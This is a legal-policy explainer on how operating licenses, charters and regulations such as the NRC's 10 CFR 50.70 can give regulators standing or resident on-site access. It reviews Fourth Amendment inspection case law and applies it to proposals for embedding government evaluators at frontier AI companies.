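# Operating Licenses and Charters as the Legal Basis for Embedded Regulator Access

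## What a license adds to a regulator's power to enter

An operating license is government permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. In the United States, a company needs one to run a nuclear reactor, and banks and aircraft factories need similar permissions. These permissions usually carry conditions that last as long as the holder keeps operating. A common condition is that government inspectors may enter the premises and read the records, in some industries every working day and without a warrant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has inspectors who normally work at the plants.

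Some members of Congress now want government evaluators inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A private company may keep officials out unless a legal rule requires it to admit them. A license is one way to create such a rule, and its effect is clearest when compared with other ways of gaining entry.

### Licenses, charters and certificates

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the general statute on how US agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". A bank's charter and a factory's certificate are therefore both licenses under the Act, but the separate names still matter because the holders get different things.

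A license in the everyday sense lets an existing company carry out a particular activity. If a utility lost its NRC license for a reactor, it could not run the reactor, but it would still be a company and own its other power stations and its offices.

Unlike a license, a charter is the government grant that creates a bank as a legal entity as well as letting it do banking business, so a bank that loses its charter has no other business to fall back on.

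A production certificate is narrower than either. It is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval for a manufacturer to make aircraft or parts to an approved design, under a quality system the agency has also approved. The design approval is a separate document, and a company can hold one without the other.

All of these arrangements follow the same sequence. A legislature first makes an activity unlawful for everyone, then lets an agency permit it for applicants who meet a standard. The agency attaches conditions that continue to bind the holder after approval. If the holder breaks them, the agency can impose a penalty or revoke the permission. In exchange for a business that nobody may lawfully carry on without accepting similar terms, the company gives the government a continuing say in how it conducts that business.

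Access lets the agency check whether a licensee keeps its side of this bargain. An applicant for a reactor license describes in writing how it will run the plant, and the agency can study that description before it decides. The agency can learn only afterwards whether the company runs the plant that way, largely from records and equipment on the company's property.

A regulation can impose the access condition on license holders generally, so the license itself need not contain it. For reactors, 10 CFR 50.70 does this. The drafter then avoids negotiating entry with each applicant and can amend the terms for all license holders at once.

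### One request, four routes

Suppose an official at a safety agency wants to read the safety log that a private company's staff kept the day before. The official has no particular suspicion, and the company holds the only copy. The official could ask for the company's consent, issue a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony), obtain a warrant, or rely on a condition of the company's license.

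| Route | Who can refuse | What refusal costs the company | When the official reads Monday's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The company, for any reason | Goodwill, or damages if it breaks a contract | Tuesday, if the company is willing |
| Subpoena or document demand | The company, until a court orders it to comply | Legal fees at first, then penalties for contempt of court | Usually weeks or months later |
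| Warrant | The judge who receives the application | Forced entry or penalties for contempt | Within hours or days, for one inspection |
| License condition | The company, but only by breaching the condition | Fines, suspension or loss of the license | Tuesday |

These times are approximate, and all of them are shorter when the company cooperates. The differences show when the company doesn't want the official to see the log.

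Agreement can be the fastest route to access and also the weakest. If the company consents, the official may be reading records within minutes. But the company chooses which records to show and what the official may disclose, and it can withdraw its consent at any time. A contract gives the company more to lose by refusing, but the company helps write the contract and can let it expire.

For frontier AI, the federal government relies on an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Six companies signed it with President Trump in September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its milestones are worded less strictly than the NRC's rule, under which a reactor licensee "shall" give inspectors access. The White House said that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their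 compliance by the end of January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Many agencies can issue a subpoena or document demand without going to a judge first. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. These are the FTC's form of subpoena for gathering evidence before possible litigation. Axios reporter Maria Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI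 companies had also received them, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

These are serious powers, and the FTC needed no AI statute or license to use them. A company that ignores such a demand risks a lawsuit, and Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. However, such a demand has several drawbacks for an official who wants Monday's log.

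A regulator that relies on subpoenas instead of license conditions can face delays. The FTC launched its probe of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and sent its document demands in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel a demand, generally within 20 days. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the company faces contempt only if it disobeys that order.

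The demand also has to fit the agency's mandate. The FTC must state what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may have violated. It would therefore investigate an AI safety incident as a consumer protection matter, for example by asking whether the company misled users about its safeguards. A dangerous event that the company had never said anything about might fit that theory poorly.

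When a regulator demands records, the company's lawyers search the files and hand over what they judge the demand to cover, while the official stays outside. A demand also covers records only up to some cutoff date, so an official who wanted to read the log every week would have to keep sending new demands. Such demands are much better suited to reconstructing a past incident than to routine checking.

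A judge decides whether to issue a warrant, and the company usually has no say beforehand. For a regulatory inspection, the official can seek an administrative warrant. A judge can grant one without suspicion of a particular violation if the inspection meets reasonable standards, such as following a neutral schedule under which the company is due for inspection. A criminal warrant would not help the official, because it requires probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is on the premises. Once the administrative warrant is granted, the official can enter and read the log on site. If the company refuses entry, it defies a court order as well as the agency.

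A warrant covers only the place and records that the judge approved, and it ordinarily authorizes one inspection. An official who wanted to return for another day's log would have to apply again. This is workable for yearly visits, but daily warrants would take too much of a judge's time.

A company that takes a license with an inspection condition agrees to inspection in advance. An official can then show identification at the gate and read the log without getting prior approval or explaining why a particular day is of interest. Courts allow some inspections of heavily regulated businesses without a warrant, within limits that the drafter of the condition has to respect.

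A company can still refuse to let inspectors in. A license condition does not by itself entitle them to force entry, and they usually don't. Instead, the agency treats the refusal as a breach, which puts the company's permission to operate in question. Under a subpoena, the agency must sue to get a log that the company withholds. The main effect of a license condition is to shift that burden to the company, which must sue to keep the log from the agency and has a valuable permission at risk while the case runs.

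A license condition that requires access is only as strong as the agency's willingness to enforce it. Closing a power plant because a manager would not open a filing cabinet is out of proportion, and the manager knows it, so a regulator with no smaller penalty available may do nothing. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine also limits what a license can require. Under it, government may not grant a benefit on condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right, such as protection from unreasonable searches. A company's lawyers would first contest how far a license can go under that doctrine.

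Agencies can combine access under a license with other legal powers. The NRC, for example, has resident inspectors and can also issue subpoenas when it needs sworn testimony or documents held by someone without a license.

### Periodic inspection, standing access and residence

"Access" can mean periodic inspection, standing access, or residence, and bills and press releases are not always clear about which. In a periodic inspection, officials arrive on a schedule or after a trigger such as an accident, carry out a specific examination, and leave. Standing access is a continuing right to enter premises and see records without requesting or justifying each visit. Residence means that the site is the inspector's normal workplace.

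Residence concerns where a person works, while standing access concerns what the law entitles that person to do. An agency may hold standing access and use it only one day a year. A company may give an outside evaluator a desk, a badge and a login but remain free to take them back, in which case the evaluator has residence without standing access. That evaluator may see as much on an ordinary day as someone with standing access, but has no legal right to stay if the company wants them to leave.

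The NRC's rule secures both, in separate provisions. In FindLaw's copy of 10 CFR 50.70, the company must provide office space on site, with about 250 square feet (23 square meters) as a guide, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment. Another paragraph gives the resident inspector "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The inspector must still show identification and follow the plant's access controls, such as those for security and radiation. The comparison with employees is useful because the company already has to let its own staff reach whatever they need to run the plant, so it cannot easily claim that giving an inspector the same access is too difficult.

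A periodic inspector reads Monday's log at the next scheduled visit, if the company has kept it. An official with standing access can read it on Tuesday but has to think to visit. A resident inspector works on site and can read every day's log as part of the morning routine.

### The position of frontier AI in December 2026

No US federal or state statute requires a license to develop frontier AI. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies do so by agreement with those companies. Licensing and on-site government evaluators exist only as proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would embed government evaluators.

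A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 resembles a licensing requirement but is closer to paid registration. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's administrative costs. The statement covers matters such as the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. The section sets no safety standard that a developer must meet before filing and includes no right of inspection, although a legislature could later attach access conditions to the registration.

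The federal government also has a hold over model releases. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them off public access, and OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but its account of the pressure on companies is plausible. Even so, an official who could delay a model's launch through export controls would still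 have no legal right to enter the company or see its logs.

### The drafter's steps

Someone who wants to turn a license into a dependable right of entry has to settle a series of matters, roughly in this order:

1. Establish when a license condition can lawfully replace a warrant.
2. Write the access clause, for which nuclear reactors offer the fullest model.
3. Choose the permission that will carry the clause. Banks accept examiners in return for a charter and deposit insurance, while Boeing accepts FAA inspectors in return for permission to manufacture.
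4. Set a penalty for refusing an inspector, as US law does for drug plants.
5. Reach companies and sites abroad, and decide whether to admit international inspectors.
6. Make the threat to revoke the license believable.
7. Pay for the inspectors, usually through fees on license holders.
8. Bring in companies that were already operating before the license existed.
9. For frontier AI, compare the result with what current bills, orders and agreements already provide on inspection.
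10. Draft the AI license itself and test it against the law.

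## When a license condition can replace a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and courts presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable. An inspector who walks through a factory or reads its logs is carrying out a search, so a license condition that allows this without a warrant must fit within an exception to the warrant requirement. License holders as different as gun dealers and falconers have argued in court that the conditions on their licenses did not fit within one.

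A license condition can generally replace a warrant when the business is in a closely regulated industry, meaning one supervised so heavily that business owners have little reason to expect privacy from inspectors. The law must also limit when inspectors come and what they examine. Many statutes add that anyone who accepts the license consents to inspection, but courts give this language less weight than drafters often assume.

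### Warrants that need no suspicion

The modern law begins with two 1967 Supreme Court decisions, which Judge Hartz (2024) recounts in *Johnson v. Smith*, a federal appeals court opinion reviewing the whole line of cases. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit found Roland Camara living in part of a building where the occupancy permit did not allow it. Camara refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the city brought criminal charges. The Court sided with Camara, reasoning that without a warrant an occupant cannot tell whether the inspection is needed, how far it may go or whether the inspector has proper authority. In *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the rule to commercial buildings, in the case of a warehouse owner who had refused a fire inspection.

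*Camara* also set a low standard for administrative warrants, which authorize searches to check compliance with regulations rather than to investigate crimes. The time since the last inspection or the type of building can justify one. After a trial court sided with the city in an Ohio landlord's case, the Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm, argued that officials should need ordinary probable cause instead.

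An agency can also avoid the need for a warrant by offering precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker can review the demand before the company faces a penalty for refusing it. This suits an occasional demand for records much better than daily entry by a regulator, because the company could ask for a review each time.

### From liquor dealers to hotels

The exception for closely regulated businesses began with liquor. In *Colonnade Catering* (1970), federal agents visited a New York caterer, broke the lock on a storeroom and took bottles they suspected had been illegally refilled. The Supreme Court held that Congress could authorize inspections of liquor businesses without a warrant, since officials had inspected them that way before the Fourth Amendment existed. But it ruled against the agents because Congress had set a fine for refusing entry and had not authorized them to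 break in.

Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell*, the Court extended the exception to guns, which had a much shorter history of federal regulation. A Treasury agent had found two sawed-off rifles in the storeroom of a pawnshop whose operator held a federal license to deal in sporting weapons. The Court contrasted guns with building defects, which are hard to hide or fix quickly, and concluded that inspections had to be unannounced, and perhaps frequent, to deter dealers from breaking the law.

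The government then tried to extend the exception to workplaces in general. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration asked to search the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business, and the manager refused. The Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. It regarded liquor and guns as unusual industries, while the workplace safety statute applied to ordinary employers. It expected most businesses to consent to inspection without a warrant. It also objected that the statute gave officials "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when.

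*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) matters most for licensing a new technology. Federal law required at least four unannounced inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines. A stone quarry company turned an inspector away, arguing in part that federal regulation of quarries dated only from 1966. The Court upheld the inspections and held that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation matter more than its age. It reasoned that a test based on age alone would lead to the "absurd" result that Congress could never authorize warrantless inspections of new industries such as nuclear power, however dangerous they were.

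This passage is an illustration, not a holding, because the case before the Court did not involve a nuclear plant. Lower courts still follow such remarks almost as closely as holdings, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Generis Entertainment, LLC v. Donley* (2026). Hartz read the passage to mean that a new industry could count as closely regulated without any history of its own if it posed a substantial new threat.

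Courts still apply the test from *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers entered a junkyard that dismantled cars, learned that the owner had neither a license nor the required records, and found stolen vehicles by checking their identification numbers. The Court upheld the search. New York's inspection provision had been in effect for only three years, but the Court treated car dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York City had inspected without warrants for at least 140 years.

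In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court emphasized how narrow the exception is. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Court held that hotels were not closely regulated and that their owners were entitled to precompliance review. It had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. *Patel* appears to be the Court's most recent full ruling on business inspections.

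### What makes an industry closely regulated

Hartz drew four factors from these decisions. The case concerned Scott Johnson and Harlene Hoyt, a married couple in Kansas. Johnson houses and trains other people's bird dogs on the couple's homestead, and state law let inspectors examine the kennel without notice or a warrant. The table compares boarding and training kennels with industries that the Supreme Court has considered.

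| Factor | Example that points toward close regulation | Example that points against it |
|---|---|---|
| History of warrantless inspection | Liquor, inspected this way since before 1791 | Boarding kennels in Kansas, inspected since 1991 |
| Extent and intrusiveness of the rules | Junkyards, which need a license, keep an inventory and mark parts with a registration number | Hotels, which need a license, pay taxes, post rates and meet sanitary standards |
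| Similar schemes elsewhere | Junkyards, with 38 similar state statutes | Boarding and training kennels, with nine |
| Danger to the public without regulation | Mining, among the most hazardous industries | Hotels, which pose no clear and significant risk |

Hartz sent the case back. Judge Kathryn Vratil held a trial in May 2025 and ruled in June (*Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, Animal Legal & Historical Center). Kansas's detailed rules on how kennels must house, clean and feed animals counted in the state's favor, but the other three factors went against it. Vratil held that the kennels were not closely regulated.

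A legislature cannot pass this test just by enacting an inspection clause. Hartz excluded the clause from the analysis because otherwise every such clause would justify itself. The industry must have its own safety rules that go beyond those ordinary businesses face. A new license with little more than a right of entry would be in a weak position.

By Hartz's count, three federal appeals courts treat an industry's danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. A drafter whose industry is dangerous can satisfy either approach by proving the danger. In a new industry, the drafter will probably have to rely mostly on this factor, since the industry will have little history and few other jurisdictions will have regulated it yet.

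The definition of the industry can also settle a case. In *Dewey*, the quarry company argued unsuccessfully that it should be treated separately from the rest of the mining industry. But in a 2023 case about government GPS tracking, the Fifth Circuit treated charter-boat fishing as an industry distinct from commercial fishing, and reversed a ruling that had upheld the tracking. Federal rules already distinguished the two, and charter boats made up a tiny share of fishing. When one license covers many kinds of company, each kind can argue that it is a distinct industry, and some of those arguments will be right.

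### The Burger criteria

Even in a closely regulated industry, a warrantless inspection scheme must meet three criteria from *Burger*. The regulation must serve a substantial government interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to further that regulation, and the statute must make inspections certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant.

**Substantial interest.** New York met this requirement in *Burger* by showing that car theft was rising and that junkyards were the major market for stolen vehicles and parts. Kansas cited animal welfare and disease. Vratil's ruling required evidence that boarding and training kennels contributed significantly to those problems, and the state had little. Its attorney general's office and livestock commissioner had opposed regulating boarding kennels because they saw no demonstrated need for it, and a legislative record like that is hard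 to correct decades later.

Governments often lose on necessity, which requires an agency to show that it could not enforce the rules well enough with consent and quick warrants. In *Liberty Coins v. Goodman* (2018), the Sixth Circuit applied this test to an Ohio law on precious-metal dealers. It upheld unannounced checks of daily transaction records and the items they described, because surprise deterred people from trading in suspect goods. It struck down provisions that opened dealers' entire businesses to search. Only one dealer in three years had refused to show an inspector records, and the state could subpoena them.

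Kansas had a similar problem, since no boarding or training kennel had refused a routine inspection since 2018. The state had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 but had never done so, although it agreed that getting one could take 15 minutes or less. Kennel owners already had 30 minutes to make themselves available once an inspector arrived. In that time an owner could replace a chewed bowl but not repair a leaking roof or heal a dog's sores, so surprise did little to help inspectors find the violations that mattered most.

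Michigan's liquor law failed on the same point in April 2026, even though liquor is the oldest closely regulated industry. The state's enforcement director swore that warrantless inspections were "the heart and soul" of compliance. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found no explanation of why the inspections were necessary or why the state's broad subpoena power would not be enough.

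These cases leave drafters with an awkward choice about whether to include a backup power to seek warrants or subpoenas. Such a power is sensible, and in *Dewey* the Supreme Court approved of a mine statute that required the government to seek an injunction when an operator refused entry. But the judges in the Ohio, Michigan and Kansas cases treated backup powers as evidence that warrantless entry was unnecessary. The better course is to keep the backup power and put on record why it would be too slow for routine use. That argument is much stronger for a safety log, which an employee could rewrite in minutes, than for a defect in a building.

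Like the warrant it replaces, the statute must make clear to the owner that the inspection is lawful and must limit what the inspector may do. The mine statute in *Dewey* met this standard because it covered every mine, set a minimum number of visits and referred to published safety standards. The Los Angeles hotel ordinance failed because it let officers choose which hotels to search and how often.

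Kansas passed this part of the test. Its regulations called for inspections on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., every 15 to 24 months at kennels with good records and every 3 to 12 months at those with recent failures. But the careful drafting of these rules could not make up for the missing evidence of danger and need.

Michigan's liquor law limited inspections to business hours or times when someone was on the premises, but it set no inspection frequency and opened the whole premises to search. The state correctly objected that the New York statute in *Burger* had set no frequency either. The district judge acknowledged this but concluded that after *Patel* courts may no longer assume regular inspections when a statute does not provide for them. Another court might be more flexible, but a drafter can avoid the argument by specifying how often inspections will occur.

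The Michigan case also shows why inspectors' powers need limits. According to the company's complaint, a state trooper investigating a car crash asked a pub for an employee's shift records, and the manager told the trooper to get a warrant. The trooper then carried out a liquor inspection. In February 2026 the Sixth Circuit held that the inspection violated the Fourth Amendment if it was used to get around the manager's refusal. An inspection power does not cover a search whose real purpose is to collect evidence of a crime.

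### Continuous access

Most of these cases involved occasional visits. Standing access raises another difficulty because an inspector who can come at any time may seem to have the unlimited discretion that worried the Court in *Barlow's* and *Patel*.

*Thompson v. Wilson* (2025) suggests a partial answer to when a license condition can replace a warrant. The First Circuit upheld a Maine rule requiring lobstermen with federal permits to carry a tracker that reports the boat's position whenever it is in the water. Officials had no discretion to abuse, because the tracker ran on every boat all the time. It also sent only time and position. On this reasoning, constant monitoring of everyone can be easier to defend than occasional searches of whomever an officer picks.

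The ruling has limits as a precedent. The lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated, as the Maine Department of Marine Resources notes in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), so the First Circuit did not have to decide whether it was. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026 (Whittle, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026), which leaves the decision in place without endorsing it. In *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief urging the Court to take the case, the Cato Institute warned that any agency could now impose continuous GPS tracking without judicial oversight. The warning seems too broad, since an agency would still have to show that the industry is closely regulated and that tracking is necessary, but Cato is right that other agencies could copy the scheme.

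The reasoning about lobster boats applies only partly to a resident inspector. If the law places an inspector at every licensed site every working day, owners know what to expect and the agency does not choose whom to visit. But the inspector still decides what to look at once inside, and a person can see far more than a tracker that reports a boat's position. None of these cases considered a resident inspector. A drafter could reduce the legal risk by listing the areas, records and systems that the inspector may examine and linking each one to a safety rule.

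### Whether accepting a license counts as consent

Consent is a separate exception to the warrant requirement, so the *Burger* criteria would hardly matter if a company consented to every future inspection by accepting a license. Government lawyers who argue that accepting a license is consent often start with *Biswell*, where the Supreme Court wrote that a gun dealer who accepts a federal license does so "with the knowledge" that inspectors will examine the business's records, guns and ammunition.

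In that sentence, the Court was explaining why a dealer in a "pervasively regulated business" had little expectation of privacy. It did not hold that signing a license application waives the Fourth Amendment, and it explained separately why gun inspections had to be unannounced.

A Kansas statute provided that acceptance of a license "shall conclusively be deemed" consent to inspection. In 2025, the court in *Johnson v. Smith* rejected this under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. Because the routine searches of kennels were themselves unreasonable, the state could not make owners agree to them each year to renew their licenses.

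Vratil permanently barred the state from conducting surprise, routine warrantless inspections of boarding and training kennels, from punishing owners who refused them, and from making license renewal depend on consent to them. The state could still inspect before granting a first license, respond to complaints, use warrants, or enter with an owner's voluntary consent. It could keep inspecting breeders and pet shops, since the case did not concern them.

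A company may be able to challenge a consent clause before any inspector arrives. California required falconers to certify every year that they would follow regulations allowing unannounced inspections. One plaintiff kept a falcon mostly in the bedroom he shared with his wife, which helps explain the objection. In *Stavrianoudakis v. USFWS*, Forrest (2024) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that forcing the falconers to choose between a license and their Fourth Amendment rights was itself an injury, so they could sue over it. They could not challenge the inspections themselves, because none of them had been inspected under the current rules. The court did not decide whether the condition was lawful.

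California then amended the certification so that applicants no longer agreed to abide by the regulations. This removed the promise that had exposed the state to a lawsuit, but the state kept the regulation authorizing unannounced inspections. In April 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the remaining claim as moot in *Stavrianoudakis v. U.S. Department of Fish & Wildlife* (2026). The falconers pointed out that the state could still suspend anyone who refused an inspection. The judge replied that a power to inspect in the future is different from making an applicant consent now. A falconer who actually faces an inspection can still challenge it.

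Governments have also won on the ground of consent. Oak Park, Michigan, requires landlords of small rental homes to sign an affidavit permitting an inspection to get a license. Brian Herschfus refused to sign, kept renting and was fined. In *Herschfus v. City of Oak Park* (Nalbandian, 2025), the Sixth Circuit upheld the requirement without asking whether landlords were closely regulated. It relied on *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which the Supreme Court let New York end a mother's welfare benefits because she refused home visits by social workers. The court reasoned that in both cases a person could refuse and lose only the benefit. Herschfus faced a misdemeanor charge for renting without a license, not for refusing an inspector.

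*Herschfus* and the Kansas ruling conflict less than they appear to. Oak Park asked for consent to one inspection before it issued a license and let landlords demand a warrant for later ones, whereas Kansas wanted repeated surprise visits after it granted the license. In *See*, the Supreme Court had declined to question licensing programs that require inspection before a business opens, and the Kansas plaintiffs did not challenge their initial inspections.

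For a regulator who wants standing access, *Herschfus* therefore helps only at the start. A government lawyer could argue that its reasoning extends to daily entry because any reasonable condition on a license is lawful. But the court stressed that people could realistically opt out, as a traveler can avoid airport screening by not flying. A company that would have to close without the license has no comparable option. These rulings are all recent and none binds courts nationwide, so a drafter should check for later appeals before relying on them.

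### Property rights in premises and secrets

A company that loses under the Fourth Amendment may still argue that the government has taken its property, which would require compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California regulation was a taking because it gave union organizers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, even though organizers were present only part of the time. Read alone, that holding would threaten any rule that gives inspectors a continuing right of entry.

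The Court still allowed for inspections, however, writing in a passage that Nalbandian quoted in the Oak Park case that government may require owners to grant access "as a condition of receiving certain benefits, without causing a taking". The condition must be connected to the reason for requiring the permit, and its burden must be roughly proportionate to the risk. Reasonable health and safety inspections will generally qualify. The farm regulation did not, because it was not tied to any benefit the farms received or any risk they posed to the public. Drafters therefore have good reason to tie access to a license and to limit that access to safety staff.

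Trade secrets raise a separate problem, since an inspector can learn them without removing anything. The main case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides for sale. Monsanto objected when the agency used its data to evaluate competitors' products and planned to disclose some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended largely on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

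From October 1972 to September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing it in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. After Congress changed the statute in 1978, applicants knew how the agency might use and disclose their data, and Monsanto could not claim a taking of data it submitted on those terms in exchange for a registration. The result therefore depends on the rules in force when the company submits its data. A legislature that promises strict secrecy and later relaxes it may have to pay for information it has already collected.

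*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits the government's ability to rely on *Monsanto* when it demands property in return for permission to do business. The Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to set aside, and refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit given in exchange. A company that was operating lawfully before a license existed could make a similar argument about its own business. The government's answer would be stronger if the license addressed a specific danger and inspectors took only the information they needed to check it.

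### A drafter's checklist

1. **Record the danger.** Gather evidence that this industry could cause the harm, and that regulating it would reduce the harm. Do this before enactment.
2. **Define the industry narrowly.** Each company covered should plainly pose the risk that justifies inspection.
3. **Enact safety rules alongside the access clause.** Inspectors need specific rules to check, and a right of entry cannot make an industry closely regulated by itself.
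4. **Explain why warrants are too slow.** Show how quickly a company could change the relevant records or equipment, and how often companies refuse entry. Deal with subpoenas too.
5. **Set the frequency and hours.** For resident inspectors, require a presence at every covered site so that officials do not choose whom to watch.
6. **List what inspectors may see.** Name the areas, records and systems, and connect each to a safety rule.
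7. **Keep criminal investigations separate.** Name the officials who may inspect, and require an ordinary warrant when the purpose is to gather evidence of a crime.
8. **Put the duty to admit inspectors in the statute or regulation.** Applicants can acknowledge that it exists, but the access should not depend on a signed waiver.
9. **Make the first penalty for refusal civil.** Give the company a prompt hearing if it has a specific objection, such as a demand that goes beyond the listed records.
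10. **Fix the confidentiality terms before collecting anything.** State who may use trade secrets, for what purpose, and when the agency may disclose them.
11. **Provide a fallback.** Authorize administrative warrants and make the access clause severable, so that inspections can continue if a court strikes it down.

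## Writing access into the license: nuclear reactors

The law requires nuclear reactor operators to admit inspectors, so the NRC does not need a signed waiver from each operator. Its authority comes from a statute, a license and a regulation.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to operate a reactor without a license. Section 161(o) lets the Commission require records and reports, and provide for inspections of licensed activities, as needed to carry out the Act's purposes. Congress granted this power in general terms, without mentioning offices, badges or resident inspectors, and left the agency to work out the details.

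The license makes those details binding on the operator. Every reactor license is subject to the Commission's regulations, including those adopted after the license was issued, so the modern access rule the NRC wrote in 1979 applied to the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, which had been running since 1970.

That rule is 10 CFR 50.70. An operator who breaks it risks a fine and, in principle, a shutdown order or the loss of the license.

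### From visits to residence

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, first issued the section in January 1956, according to the amendment history in the NRC's *§ 50.70 Inspections*. For two decades inspectors worked from regional offices and traveled to the plants. After a trial at a few sites, the NRC authorized a national program of resident inspectors in 1977.

Resident inspectors needed workspace and daily access to the site, so in August 1979 the NRC amended section 50.70 to require operators to provide both.

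In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC responded by expanding the program to at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The accident also led the agency to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones, according to the Innovation Reform Project (2026). Utilities complained that the stricter regime's emphasis on detailed rules distracted them from significant safety issues. In 2000, under pressure from Congress, the NRC replaced its system for rating plants with the Reactor Oversight Process, which still determines what inspectors check.

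### What each clause of 50.70 does

Paragraph (a) requires license holders to let authorized NRC representatives inspect their records, premises, activities and nuclear materials. Because the list includes activities, an inspector can watch operators test a pump instead of just reading the results. Applicants and construction permit holders have the same duty, so the NRC can inspect pipes and welds before concrete covers them.

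Inspectors may examine only what is "related to the license", and the inspection must be necessary for the purposes of the nuclear statutes. A utility could therefore refuse to open its files on an unrelated wind farm.

When the NRC asks, the operator must provide a rent-free office for the agency's exclusive use, with heating, air conditioning, light, power and cleaning, so the inspector doesn't have to borrow a desk from the people under inspection. The office must be convenient to the plant and give the inspector visual and acoustic privacy, so a worker can report a problem without a supervisor watching or overhearing. The NRC brings its own communication equipment, so an inspector's calls to the regional office need not go through the operator's system.

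The NRC's rule, as reproduced on FindLaw, sets standards for the office space to keep an uncooperative operator from offering an unsuitable room. The space must fit a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting NRC staff, and its quality should generally match that of other offices on the site. A trailer can meet the guideline of 250 square feet. A senior NRC official has to approve the space, which settles most disputes about whether it is adequate.

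Paragraph (b)(3) addresses delay by guaranteeing inspectors "immediate unfettered access" equal to an employee's. Inspectors must identify themselves and comply with the plant's access controls, but the plant may not delay them for any other reason, such as a manager's absence or a busy maintenance schedule. The right extends to other inspectors whom the NRC's regional office identifies as likely to visit, so specialists and substitutes do not have to negotiate entry. The NRC's rules for spent fuel storage sites, as reproduced by FindLaw, contain the same clause.

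Paragraph (b)(4), which the NRC added in 1988, lets inspectors move around a plant unannounced. Everyone at a plant knows that it has resident inspectors, but the control room crew need not know when one is coming. Employees and contractors at power reactors may not tell others on site that an inspector has arrived or is present, for example by phoning ahead after checking the inspector's badge, unless the inspector asks them to.

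Section 50.70 contains no penalty, no rules on trade secrets and no right to question staff, so someone copying it would have to look elsewhere for these provisions. A separate rule, 10 CFR 19.15, lets NRC inspectors consult workers privately. Other rules cover the fees that pay for inspectors and international inspectors' access to US plants.

### Escorts at Point Beach

Within weeks of the 1979 amendment, an NRC inspector questioned how Point Beach was applying it. Wisconsin Electric Power Company, which ran the plant, replied in October that it intended to comply by holding an entrance meeting and then giving the inspector an escort. NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities* reproduces much of the company's letter, along with the agency's response.

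The company argued that an unfamiliar visitor could endanger the plant or be hurt, and that the NRC would not cover damage an inspector caused. It also objected to how the agency had written the rule. The proposed version had provided for establishing the purpose and scope of an inspection so that the plant could plan for it. The final version dropped that sentence and added the word "unfettered", and the NRC had not asked for public comment on the change.

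Some of this was reasonable, since a reactor has areas where a stranger should not go alone. But the company's plan would have defeated much of the rule's purpose. If an inspector arrived unannounced outside normal hours, the company might have to call in an escort first, a delay it considered minor. Staff could use that time to correct a problem or finish a missing record. The escort would also know what the inspector had looked at and which workers had talked to the inspector.

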